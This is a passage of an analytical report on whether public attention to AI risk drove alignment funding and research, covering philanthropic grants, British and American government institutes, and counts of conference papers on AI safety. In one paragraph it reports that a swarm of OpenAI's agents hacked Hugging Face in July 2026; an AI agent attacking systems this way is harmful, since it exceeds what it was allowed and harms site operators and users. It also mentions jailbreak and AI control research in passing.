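| 2017 | 43 | 23 | 23 | Low |
| 2018 | 4 | 14 | 14 | Low |
| 2019 | 64 | 74 | 19 | Low |
| 2020 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Low |
| 2021 | 82 | 72 | 33 | Low |
| 2022 | 72 | 75 | 75 | Low |
| 2023 | 46 | 48 | 48 | High from March |

The 2017 peak shrinks by almost half, the 2021 peak disappears, and 2022 becomes the highest year. Keeping CSET's grants but spreading Open Philanthropy's payments to it evenly over their terms gives totals of about 57, 99 and 72 for the last three years, so 2022 is still the highest.

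Other policy grants remain in the table. Subtracting the database's governance figures ($3.6 million, $10.3 million and $18.4 million) leaves about $30 million for 2021, $64 million for 2022 and $30 million for 2023, so the data no longer support the claim that grants were lower in 2023 than in 2021. Grants still fell between 2022 and 2023, and late posting is unlikely to explain the drop, since McAleese was still updating the data a year after 2023 ended. Berger (2024) also wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grantmaking on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics, "hasn't increased much yet".

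Nearly all of the roughly $72 million granted in 2022 came before the surge in public attention. Grants dated December, the first month after ChatGPT's release, total $1.3 million.

Many of the 2022 grants probably also paid for work in later years. If half of that year's $64 million were counted in 2023 instead, 2023 would have the larger total, at about $62 million compared with $32 million in 2022. Spreading the grants out is better for estimating how much research took place in 2023, but judging whether that year's headlines persuaded donors requires counting grants in the year the donors decided to make them.

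### Money around the peaks of attention

The small peak of 2014 and 2015 fits the attention explanation best. After the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's total for 2015, $1.2 million, went to the same institute to fund more of the proposals it received. These gifts came soon after a burst of publicity and paid for the kind of research that the open letter asked for. But the donors were in contact with the organisers, so a private conversation might have achieved as much as the publicity did.

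The second-largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), did give much more in 2023. It distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of that money goes to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The totals that Manifund quotes from the fund imply that it gave about $43 million from 2019 to 2022, or $11 million a year. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025.

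This looks like a lasting increase, since giving tripled in a year of high attention and then stayed near its new level through the political trough. The pattern would look the same if Tallinn had been reacting to GPT-4 or had more money to give. The fund's total rose again to $64 million in 2026, but Tallinn gave only $34 million of the main round. Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor, gave the other $29 million.

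*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmakers since the start of 2023, not all of them focused on AI. Four of them were committing a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million, some of it from existing donors, including Tallinn. If the surge in attention brought new money into philanthropy in 2023, these funds account for very little of it.

In at least one case, funding came before public attention. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023. The next month the centre published its statement on extinction risk, which Berger counts among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grants. A statistical study that assumed attention leads to grants would get the order of events wrong in this case.

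The idea that donors follow politicians fits worst with 2024 and early 2025, when political interest in AI safety was low. Berger's 2025 review found that policymakers were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. Coefficient Giving nonetheless more than doubled its commitments from 2024 to 2025, and both totals come from the same statement, so a change of source can't explain the increase. AI was improving throughout, and the public was about as worried as before. The increase rules out a close, immediate link between political interest and this donor's funding, but not a delayed response to the political interest of 2023.

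A shortage of staff could explain such a delay. Funders need people to find and check grants, and Berger described the funder's expansion in 2023 as more about hiring than about money. Staffing was still the limit in 2026. Staff at Coefficient Giving argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that finding founders for missing organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than waiting for applications. So a decision made in 2023, whether because of headlines or GPT-4, could easily have produced its largest grants two or three years later.

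### What happened when FTX collapsed

Cryptocurrency fortunes offer a better test of donor wealth, because they rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with AI.

In 2021, when AI risk received little news coverage, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. An anonymous donor also gave $15.6 million in cryptocurrency to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. The larger gift was eight times Open Philanthropy's recorded total for the year, and McAleese left it out of the annual series. Including it would make 2021 the highest year on any chart before 2026, but the total would be a misleading measure of research because the Future of Life Institute can hold the money for years. Manifund reports that the institute's grants page for 2025 lists eight grants totalling $7.1 million.

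The FTX Future Fund, which gave away the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spent faster. McAleese estimated from the fund's database that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, well above the $18.7 million in named grants. McAleese warned that the estimate could be too high if the fund never paid some grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some recipients had to return money.

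No change in public opinion about AI caused the loss of FTX's funding. Philanthropic totals fell in 2023 despite the large rise in public attention to AI that began the month FTX collapsed, which suggests that attention was not the main influence on them. The funders in McAleese's data gave about $119 million in 2022, including FTX. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million. The loss of FTX accounts for $32 million of that $39 million fall. Using the lower estimate for FTX also reduces the 2022 total, and FTX then accounts for about three quarters of a smaller fall.

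It wasn't a perfectly clean experiment, because the other donors reacted. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. The fund's collapse cut the money that Open Philanthropy expected for catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy generally assumes that if a field has half as much money, an extra dollar there does about twice as much good. On that reasoning, it now had a reason to spend more, and it did help some of the stranded organisations. Without this help, total funding would probably have fallen further.

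### When Good Ventures lost half its assets

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz held a lot of shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had recovered half the loss.

AI grants were higher in 2022 than in any other year of the corrected series, though they should have been low that year if wealth determined them from year to year. Total giving also rose, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million, even though Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work on global health, by $150 million midway through the year (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

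Berger explains why the loss should reduce health funding more than funding for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy funds whatever clears a bar for good done per dollar, and it has to raise that bar when it has less money. The available health grants are similar in value and close to the bar, so raising it slightly excludes many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks vary much more in value, and the ones it funds tend to be far above the bar, so raising it excludes few of them. Donor wealth can therefore change a lot without much effect on the AI budget, at least until the losses become extreme.

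However, Open Philanthropy had also paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, and it lifted the pause only in early 2023. The low 2023 total is therefore weaker evidence about attention, since part of the year was spent recovering from financial trouble.

Wealth explains the 2025 increase in AI funding better. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes that year, up more than 50 percent, which implies roughly $670 million in 2024. AI's share rose from about 25 percent in 2024 ($168 million) to about 35 percent in 2025 ($351 million). At a 25 percent share, AI would have received about $250 million in 2025. So a little under half of the $183 million increase came from a larger overall budget, and the rest came from a decision to spend a larger share of it on AI.

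That decision needs another explanation, and wealth can't provide it. The funder itself mostly credits progress in AI and the prospect of new donors.

### The rush of 2026

The Resolution grant shows how quickly funding totals now change. Resolution is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental alignment work. According to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

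Of the $160 million, $108 million is the base, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. A total based on commitments could therefore include money that Resolution never receives. Even the base is more than everything Open Philanthropy recorded for AI risk in 2021. Unlike most large entries, this one is mostly for alignment research, with very little for policy work.

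The 2026 total needs the same correction as before. Coefficient Giving recently granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Subtracting the later years of both grants and Resolution's conditional money removes about $132 million from the expected $1 billion. That would still leave more than $860 million, over twice the 2025 figure.

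In July, a month before the $352 million in August grants, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. The hack could have affected the August total, because grants now go through quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. But its staff had started speeding up the process in the spring, before the hack. Any effect of the hack would also not necessarily be due to public attention, since the hack was both a news story and new evidence of what AI agents can do.

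Other funders have grown as well. Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving's share of the total drops from 72 to 54 percent. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025 and once aimed for $200 million in 2026, though it has since removed the page with that target.

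The largest newcomer on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund guesses $250 million for the year. Resilience includes the safety of AI models, but also biological threats, cyber threats and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation hadn't published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to alignment.

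### Donors who own AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it has more to give when investors value the company more highly. In its announcement, Resolution also expects a great deal of money once Anthropic sells shares to the public, when Anthropic's staff could turn their stakes into donations. The title of Smith's interview puts the wider Silicon Valley boom in giving at $40 billion. That figure covers every cause, and most of the money hasn't arrived. But if 1 percent of it reached AI safety each year, that $400 million would exceed Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025.

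Some older donors have ties to AI companies too. When Anthropic announced its first big investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic), another funder on Manifund's list. The grant records don't show how much of their stakes these donors have kept or given away.

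So public excitement about AI could help fund alignment research even if the public isn't worried about AI. People use chatbots, companies pay for them, investors bid up the shares, and some of the shareholders care about safety and may donate. Coefficient Giving is already making grants to expand organisations, partly so that they can use the new donors' money well when it comes.

This link would be hard to see in a chart of attention and grants, because a donation can come years after a rise in share prices. Its effect would also be hard to separate from that of AI progress, which raises share prices and worries donors at the same time. The clearest test would be a crash in AI shares while the models kept improving. If valuations matter most, giving should fall, as it did after FTX collapsed. Donors moved mainly by their beliefs about AI should instead give a larger share of what they have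 left, roughly as Open Philanthropy did in 2022.

Some funders have deliberately limited their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to direct about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. For donors who do hold AI shares, successful advocacy could reduce the money available for research, since a law that slowed AI companies would probably lower the value of the shares these donors plan to give away.

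## Government budgets and programmes

Politicians need votes, so government money for alignment research should follow public attention more closely than donors' money does. Britain is the best place to check this because its government has put more money into AI safety than those of the United States, Canada or Australia, and its ministers have published their reasons at almost every step.

### How Britain's taskforce turned to safety

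The British government first announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, in a review of foreign and defence policy on 13 March 2023. GPT-4 came out the next day, and the letter asking for a pause came out on 22 March. The letter therefore can't have caused the taskforce, although ChatGPT could have.

The money followed on 24 April. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers gave mainly economic reasons: growth, better public services and "sovereign" capabilities. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on public sector procurement. They included safety largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust. The cabinet had agreed the week before that it was vital to keep public confidence in AI.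 *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, in the trade publication UKAuthority, described the taskforce as a response to growing awareness of ChatGPT's potential and to concerns about it.

By 18 June the same £100 million had a different main purpose. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the months before Britain's summit that autumn. Hogarth, the new chair, said AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

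In those eight weeks, Hinton had left Google, the extinction statement had come out, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to build "God-like" AI, so the government gave the job to someone who was already a public advocate of caution. His appointment is the clearest sign in the British record that the warnings of 2023 affected research, but it doesn't show up in spending figures because the budget did not change.

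The documents don't distinguish the effect of the public warnings from that of the private ones. Sunak could have read the extinction statement in a newspaper or heard the same worry in person from the people who signed it.

### What changed with the name in 2025

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name would fit the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that it would match "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom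 of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

A news report by Quinn offered another explanation, that Britain was following Washington. President Trump had just revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI risks and wanted American companies to concentrate on winning. The timing fits Quinn's explanation at least as well as Kyle's, because the politics had changed while public concern, at least in American polls, had not moved much.

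The more important part of the letter for alignment is near the end, where Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. The institute's later actions are consistent with that view. When it opened a new research fund soon after the renaming, a UK government press release quoted Hogarth calling alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. A new research agenda followed on 6 May. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, describes a mission to build scientific evidence on the most serious risks.

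In July, five months after removing the word "safety" from its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, its biggest commitment to alignment and its largest programme for outside alignment researchers. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon. The computing matters because university researchers usually can't afford experiments on large models.

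Some of that money came from outside the government. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the £27 million total, and that the first 60 projects were in eight countries. In February 2026 Capacity expected a second round that year, but the institute now considers that unlikely.

### The British institute's budget and staff

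The government set the institute's long-term budget in the middle of that trough. In June 2025 it allocated £240 million as part of a £2 billion package for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* confirmed the sum for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent.)

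That comes to £60 million a year. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, so the settlement either held its budget roughly level in cash or cut it slightly, depending on whether the two figures cover the same costs. Prices will rise over the four years, so even a level budget will buy less each year. DSIT's overall research budget was growing faster than prices at the time, so ministers were protecting the institute but not making it a priority.

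Staff numbers are vaguer, and too vague to show whether the team was still growing. In July 2026, DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reported that the team had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Three months later, the AI minister also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts.

By then the institute had outlasted the government that founded it and the next one. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, took over in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT, but Computer Weekly reported that AI policy was gaining prominence, with a minister at cabinet level. That November, Burnham credited Sunak with establishing the institute when he spoke to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

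This is the best example in the government evidence of a lasting increase in funding. A budget that didn't exist in 2022 reached about £60 million a year and stayed there while politicians' interest fell. But AI also kept improving. Kyle's letter mentions a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the abilities that matter most for national security, which would have been a reason to continue the funding even if nobody had signed a letter in 2023.

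### Why ministers added money in 2026

On 24 October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as part of a larger package for the Budget four days later. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at around £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier settlement, the institute's budget will average £90 million a year, over a third more than the £66 million it had before.

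Ministers did talk about public opinion this time. Twelve days before the announcement, the AI minister said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that people were naturally anxious about their jobs and their children's future. Narayan added that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and was right to expect the government to take the warnings seriously.

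The Treasury's AI package gave less to jobs than would be expected if public anxiety had decided how to divide the money. It included £10 million a year to study how AI would reshape work, £165 million for biosecurity, and £130 million in total for two new cyber defence schemes. Biosecurity and cyber defence are mostly the worries of security officials and AI specialists. Concern about jobs may have helped to create the political demand for some kind of AI package, with experts then deciding what it contained.

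Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding with security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased pressure on governments. As with the philanthropic grants of August 2026, the headlines and new technical evidence of danger came at the same time.

Burnham's own explanation, a month after the Budget, relied more on experts than on voters. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions conversations with the institute and with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a cyberattack on the department that pays welfare benefits. Burnham also told the committee that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The day before, the institute had written to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster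 than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage aloud and had the letter published.

By 2026, a body that politicians had created during one surge of attention was helping to produce the next. The letter came too late to explain the October funding, but it makes the British case harder to interpret from now on, because attention and research funding will each partly cause the other.

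It is unclear how much of this reaches alignment. The institute lists seven example research areas, including alignment and control (keeping an AI system in check even if it is somewhat misaligned). Much of the rest concerns misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. That is valuable safety work, but a model that helps a terrorist on request fails in a different way from one that pursues its own goals.

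### The United States

The first American programme close to alignment research owed little to public attention. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for a large share of university science, planned its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme before ChatGPT came out. The programme had $20 million, split evenly between 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of it. It supported research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, detecting "unknown unknowns", and working out the internal logic of trained models. A private donor and some science officials had set the programme up before public attention took off, although it started at about the same time.

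The American AI Safety Institute fits the attention explanation better. The Biden administration announced it during the week of the Bletchley summit and put it inside the government's standards agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, nearly nine times as much, though Britain has a fifth of the United States' population.

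In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, but its remit narrowed to standards and demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also became responsible for examining rival countries' AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. Its budget barely changed, and Congress again provided up to $10 million for 2026.

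The American renaming therefore went further than the British one, because it changed the organisation's purpose. It also had little to do with public concern, which had barely changed. A new president with a different view of regulation is enough to explain it. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan still recommended government research on the technical problems of interpretability, control and robustness, but didn't justify it in terms of AI safety.

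The Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026) reports that the government froze or cancelled about $700 million of NSF grants in 2025, which is 35 times the size of the whole safe-learning programme. The president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 57 percent for 2026 and, after Congress refused, by 55 percent for 2027. The NSF still spent much of its 2025 budget by paying more multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new ones. By spring 2026 its grantmaking had slowed drastically, and in April the administration removed every member of its board.

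The shortage of new grants in 2025 had nothing to do with AI and also affected researchers who study cancer or volcanoes, so any fall in university alignment funding that year is not good evidence that politicians were losing interest in AI safety. The shortage is still likely to hurt a young subject like alignment more than an old one, because fewer of its researchers already hold grants.

### ARIA, Canada and Australia

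Britain also funds research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where programme directors choose what to fund with more independence from ministers. One of them, David Dalrymple, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs to check whether another system's actions were safe.

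The funding has continued, but its focus has changed. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and the call for new proposals is for cybersecurity. An Oxford team is still working on formal certification of AI agents, but a project on the mathematical theory of learning and AI safety has closed, along with several others in pure theory. Using AI to verify a power grid's software is a different problem from making the AI itself trustworthy, though it is useful and some of the same tools could help with alignment. AI agents had become far better at writing proofs and finding security holes, which is enough to explain the shift without any fall in public attention. ARIA's total budget is due to rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029/30.

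Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI Safety Institute in 2024. Australia announced one in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Australian ministers chose the word "safety" nine months after Britain dropped it from its own institute's name, which is slight evidence that not every government lost interest in the subject in 2025.

| Institute | Money | What changed in 2025 | Lasting step-up? |
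|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m a year, then £240m over four years, plus £120m | Name; more work on crime; a new alignment fund | Yes, through two changes of prime minister |
| United States | Up to $10m in 2024 and again in 2026 | Name and remit, with little change in money | Small, and more for testing than alignment |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | No test yet, since the first grant was still running | Too early |
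| Australia | A$29.9m | Newly announced | Too early |

All of these countries experienced the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so none can serve as a control group. Comparing Britain with the United States is still informative. People in both countries could use the same models and read the same open letters, so neither AI progress nor the public warnings explain why Britain spent nearly nine times as much. Sunak's personal interest in hosting a summit probably explains part of the gap. A British prime minister can also commit £100 million without bargaining with a separately elected legislature. Attention may have given both governments a reason to act, while a few people in office decided how much to spend.

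### Did governments overtake philanthropists?

The 323-event database from earlier sections includes a claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is about right for commitments made in that year alone. The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million, compared with roughly $80 million from the three main philanthropic funders.

However, the result depends almost entirely on a single announcement. The £100 million was initial funding for a new taskforce, and governments don't pay out that much in a new body's first eight months. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to about $62 million for 2023. Adding the NSF's $10 million for the year, minus the quarter that Open Philanthropy funded, brings the government total to about $70 million, slightly less than the philanthropic total. In April 2023, ministers also hadn't yet decided to spend the taskforce's money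 mainly on safety.

Across all years, the database itemises about $764 million in grants. Five government entries make up $309 million of this:

- British institute: $159 million
- ARIA: $74 million
- Canada: $36.5 million
- NSF: $20 million
- Australia: $19.7 million

The British figure is almost exactly the sum of the £100 million taskforce and the £27 million Alignment Project at $1.25 to the pound. If it was calculated that way, it counts OpenAI's £5.6 million as government money, just as the NSF entry counts Open Philanthropy's $5 million. The database also leaves out donors' annual totals and pledges to avoid counting money twice. This rule is sensible, but it lowers the total for philanthropy more than the total for government, because a government usually announces one large, easily found sum, while donors' public lists are late and incomplete.

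Philanthropic funding was well above government funding by 2025. A generous estimate of government spending is $145 million a year. This consists of $88 million for the British institute, $20 million for ARIA (its £59 million spread over four years), $10 million for CAISI, $7 million for Canada and $20 million for Australia, counting Australia's full amount in one year. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

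The government and philanthropic totals both include safety work other than alignment. A narrower comparison also favours philanthropy. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, less than a quarter of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution. Britain's extra £120 million for its institute, which ministers announced as a major investment, is worth about as much as that single grant.

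A government provides more than money. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and it can test leading models before their release, which is access a foundation can't easily buy. But a foundation can hire the people who do the work. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously the institute's chief scientist.

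## Counts of published papers and their topics

Between 2019 and 2026, AI safety's share of the papers at three leading AI conferences rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. The steepest rise came in 2024, a year after public attention to loss of control peaked. That is about the delay we would expect if attention had caused the rise. But academics also got capable language models to study in 2023, which could also explain it.

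### How a language model sorted 55,794 papers

These figures come from a 2026 project that BlueDot Impact helped fund. It covered every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main general conferences on machine learning, had accepted since 2019. A language model read the titles and abstracts and sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general AI research. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

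| Conference year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the missing NeurIPS papers shouldn't distort the 2026 percentage much. Shares are more informative than counts because the conferences grew so fast. Still, if the safety share had stayed at its 2022 level, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

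A lot of safety research never reaches these conferences and comes out instead as blog posts, company reports, workshop papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took most of their 1,780 safety papers from the output of 35 research groups and individual researchers. The conference count therefore measures how far safety has spread into ordinary AI research better than it measures how much the dedicated field produces.

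When a model classifies papers from their abstracts alone, the count also depends on how authors describe their work. Suppose a team studied offensive chatbot answers in 2021 and called the problem "toxicity", then did much the same work in 2024 but called it "safety" because the word had become popular. The count of safety papers would rise without any change in the research. Some of the growth is probably due to such relabelling, but nobody has measured how much.

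### Other counts, with other definitions

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three, and found almost the same trend. The safety share was 0.5 percent in 2020, 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025. Both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, which makes the similarity of their results weaker evidence. But Silva also ran another developer's model on a sample, and the two models' results matched for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. After allowing for chance, agreement was much lower on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count.

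The jump is harder to see in counts that define safety more broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts articles across the whole academic literature and includes topics such as data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning. *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 percent. ETO's next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312 percent and an especially large rise in 2023. Safety made up about 2 percent of AI research in both periods because the rest of AI research was growing too.

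Two studies found that AI safety publications were increasing years before ChatGPT. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases up to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found growth from 2016, which they attributed partly to deep learning.

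Juric and colleagues thought that practical applications in areas such as medicine, transport and robotics were driving the growing topics. The open letter of January 2015 doesn't explain the growth very well, because reward hacking, which is much closer to the letter's theme of machines doing what people want, got little attention. The journal with the most technical safety papers in their search was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and many of the papers concerned older methods such as decision trees. "Interpretability" in a 2019 count therefore often meant something different from looking inside a large language model. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which avoids some of this mixing.

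### Does the 2024 jump fit the attention of 2023?

Conference papers appear months after their authors finish them. ICLR's submission deadline for its 2023 conference was in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ICML's was in January 2023. NeurIPS's was on 17 May, eight weeks after the letter asking for a pause and two weeks before the statement on extinction. Very few of the 101 safety papers of 2023 could have been responses to those warnings. The first deadline that gave a newcomer about six months to respond was ICLR's in September 2023, for the 2024 conference.

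| Conferences | Deadlines | Safety share | Share compared with year before | Attention around the deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September 2022; January and May 2023 | 1.5% | 1.6 times | Low, then rising steeply |
| 2024 | September 2023; February and May 2024 | 4.2% | 2.7 times | High, then cooling in politics |
| 2025 | October 2024; January and May 2025 | 6.1% | 1.5 times | Political trough |
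| 2026 | September 2025; January 2026 | 8.3% | 1.4 times | Rising, mostly over jobs and data centres |

So the timing fits, and counts of preprints, which don't have to wait for a conference, support this. A search of preprints for safety terms, included in the 323-event database, found 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The count doubled in 2023, the year of the warnings, and grew even faster in 2024.

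Grants can't explain much of a rise this quick. A donor who became alarmed in April 2023 would have had to find a recipient and approve the grant, and the recipient would have had to hire someone to do the research, all before a submission deadline in September or February. Most 2024 authors must already have had a job or a doctoral place and changed their topic.

Researchers also had new models to study. OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers in March 2023. Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in February and a successor, which almost anyone could download, in July. Interpretability research requires access to a model's internal workings, which downloadable models provide. Research on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to do things it was trained to refuse, requires a chatbot that refuses things, and hardly any academics had one before late 2022. Academics could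 therefore have started on either topic because the models had become available, in the same months as the extinction statement, even if they had paid no attention to the public debate about AI.

This common cause is hard to remove, but three comparisons help a little.

Ethics researchers got the same models at the same time as safety researchers, so if access were the whole explanation, papers on fairness, privacy and similar harms should have risen too. Silva found that their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent from 2020 to 2025, while safety's rose thirteenfold and overtook it. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, ethics had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies' research was also concentrating on alignment and testing while their interest in bias declined. Something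 favoured safety in particular, possibly the loss-of-control warnings of 2023. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the access explanation, because fairness researchers already had hiring tools and face recognition systems to study, whereas language models were the first good subject for much of safety research.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, which also makes it unlikely that safety research grew mainly by absorbing ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keyword lists and a language model to find 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics at twelve conferences. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one group. This evidence is only moderate, though, because half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists.

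According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, articles on large language models increased by 886 percent, or nearly tenfold, between 2019 and 2024. If safety papers had stayed a fixed fraction of language-model papers, they would have increased nearly tenfold too. At the three conferences, they rose 41-fold, from 9 to 370. The 41-fold figure is very unstable because it starts from only nine papers, and the two counts cover different literatures, but the gap suggests that safety gained ground even among people who study language models.

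Much of the growth in safety research happened outside the countries where public attention is easiest to measure, which is some evidence that attention didn't drive it. The letters and summits of 2023 were mostly British and American. Yet according to ETO, the number of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States and 119 percent in Britain between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. The warnings may still have had an effect, since research of every kind has been expanding in China and India and ETO defines safety research broadly.

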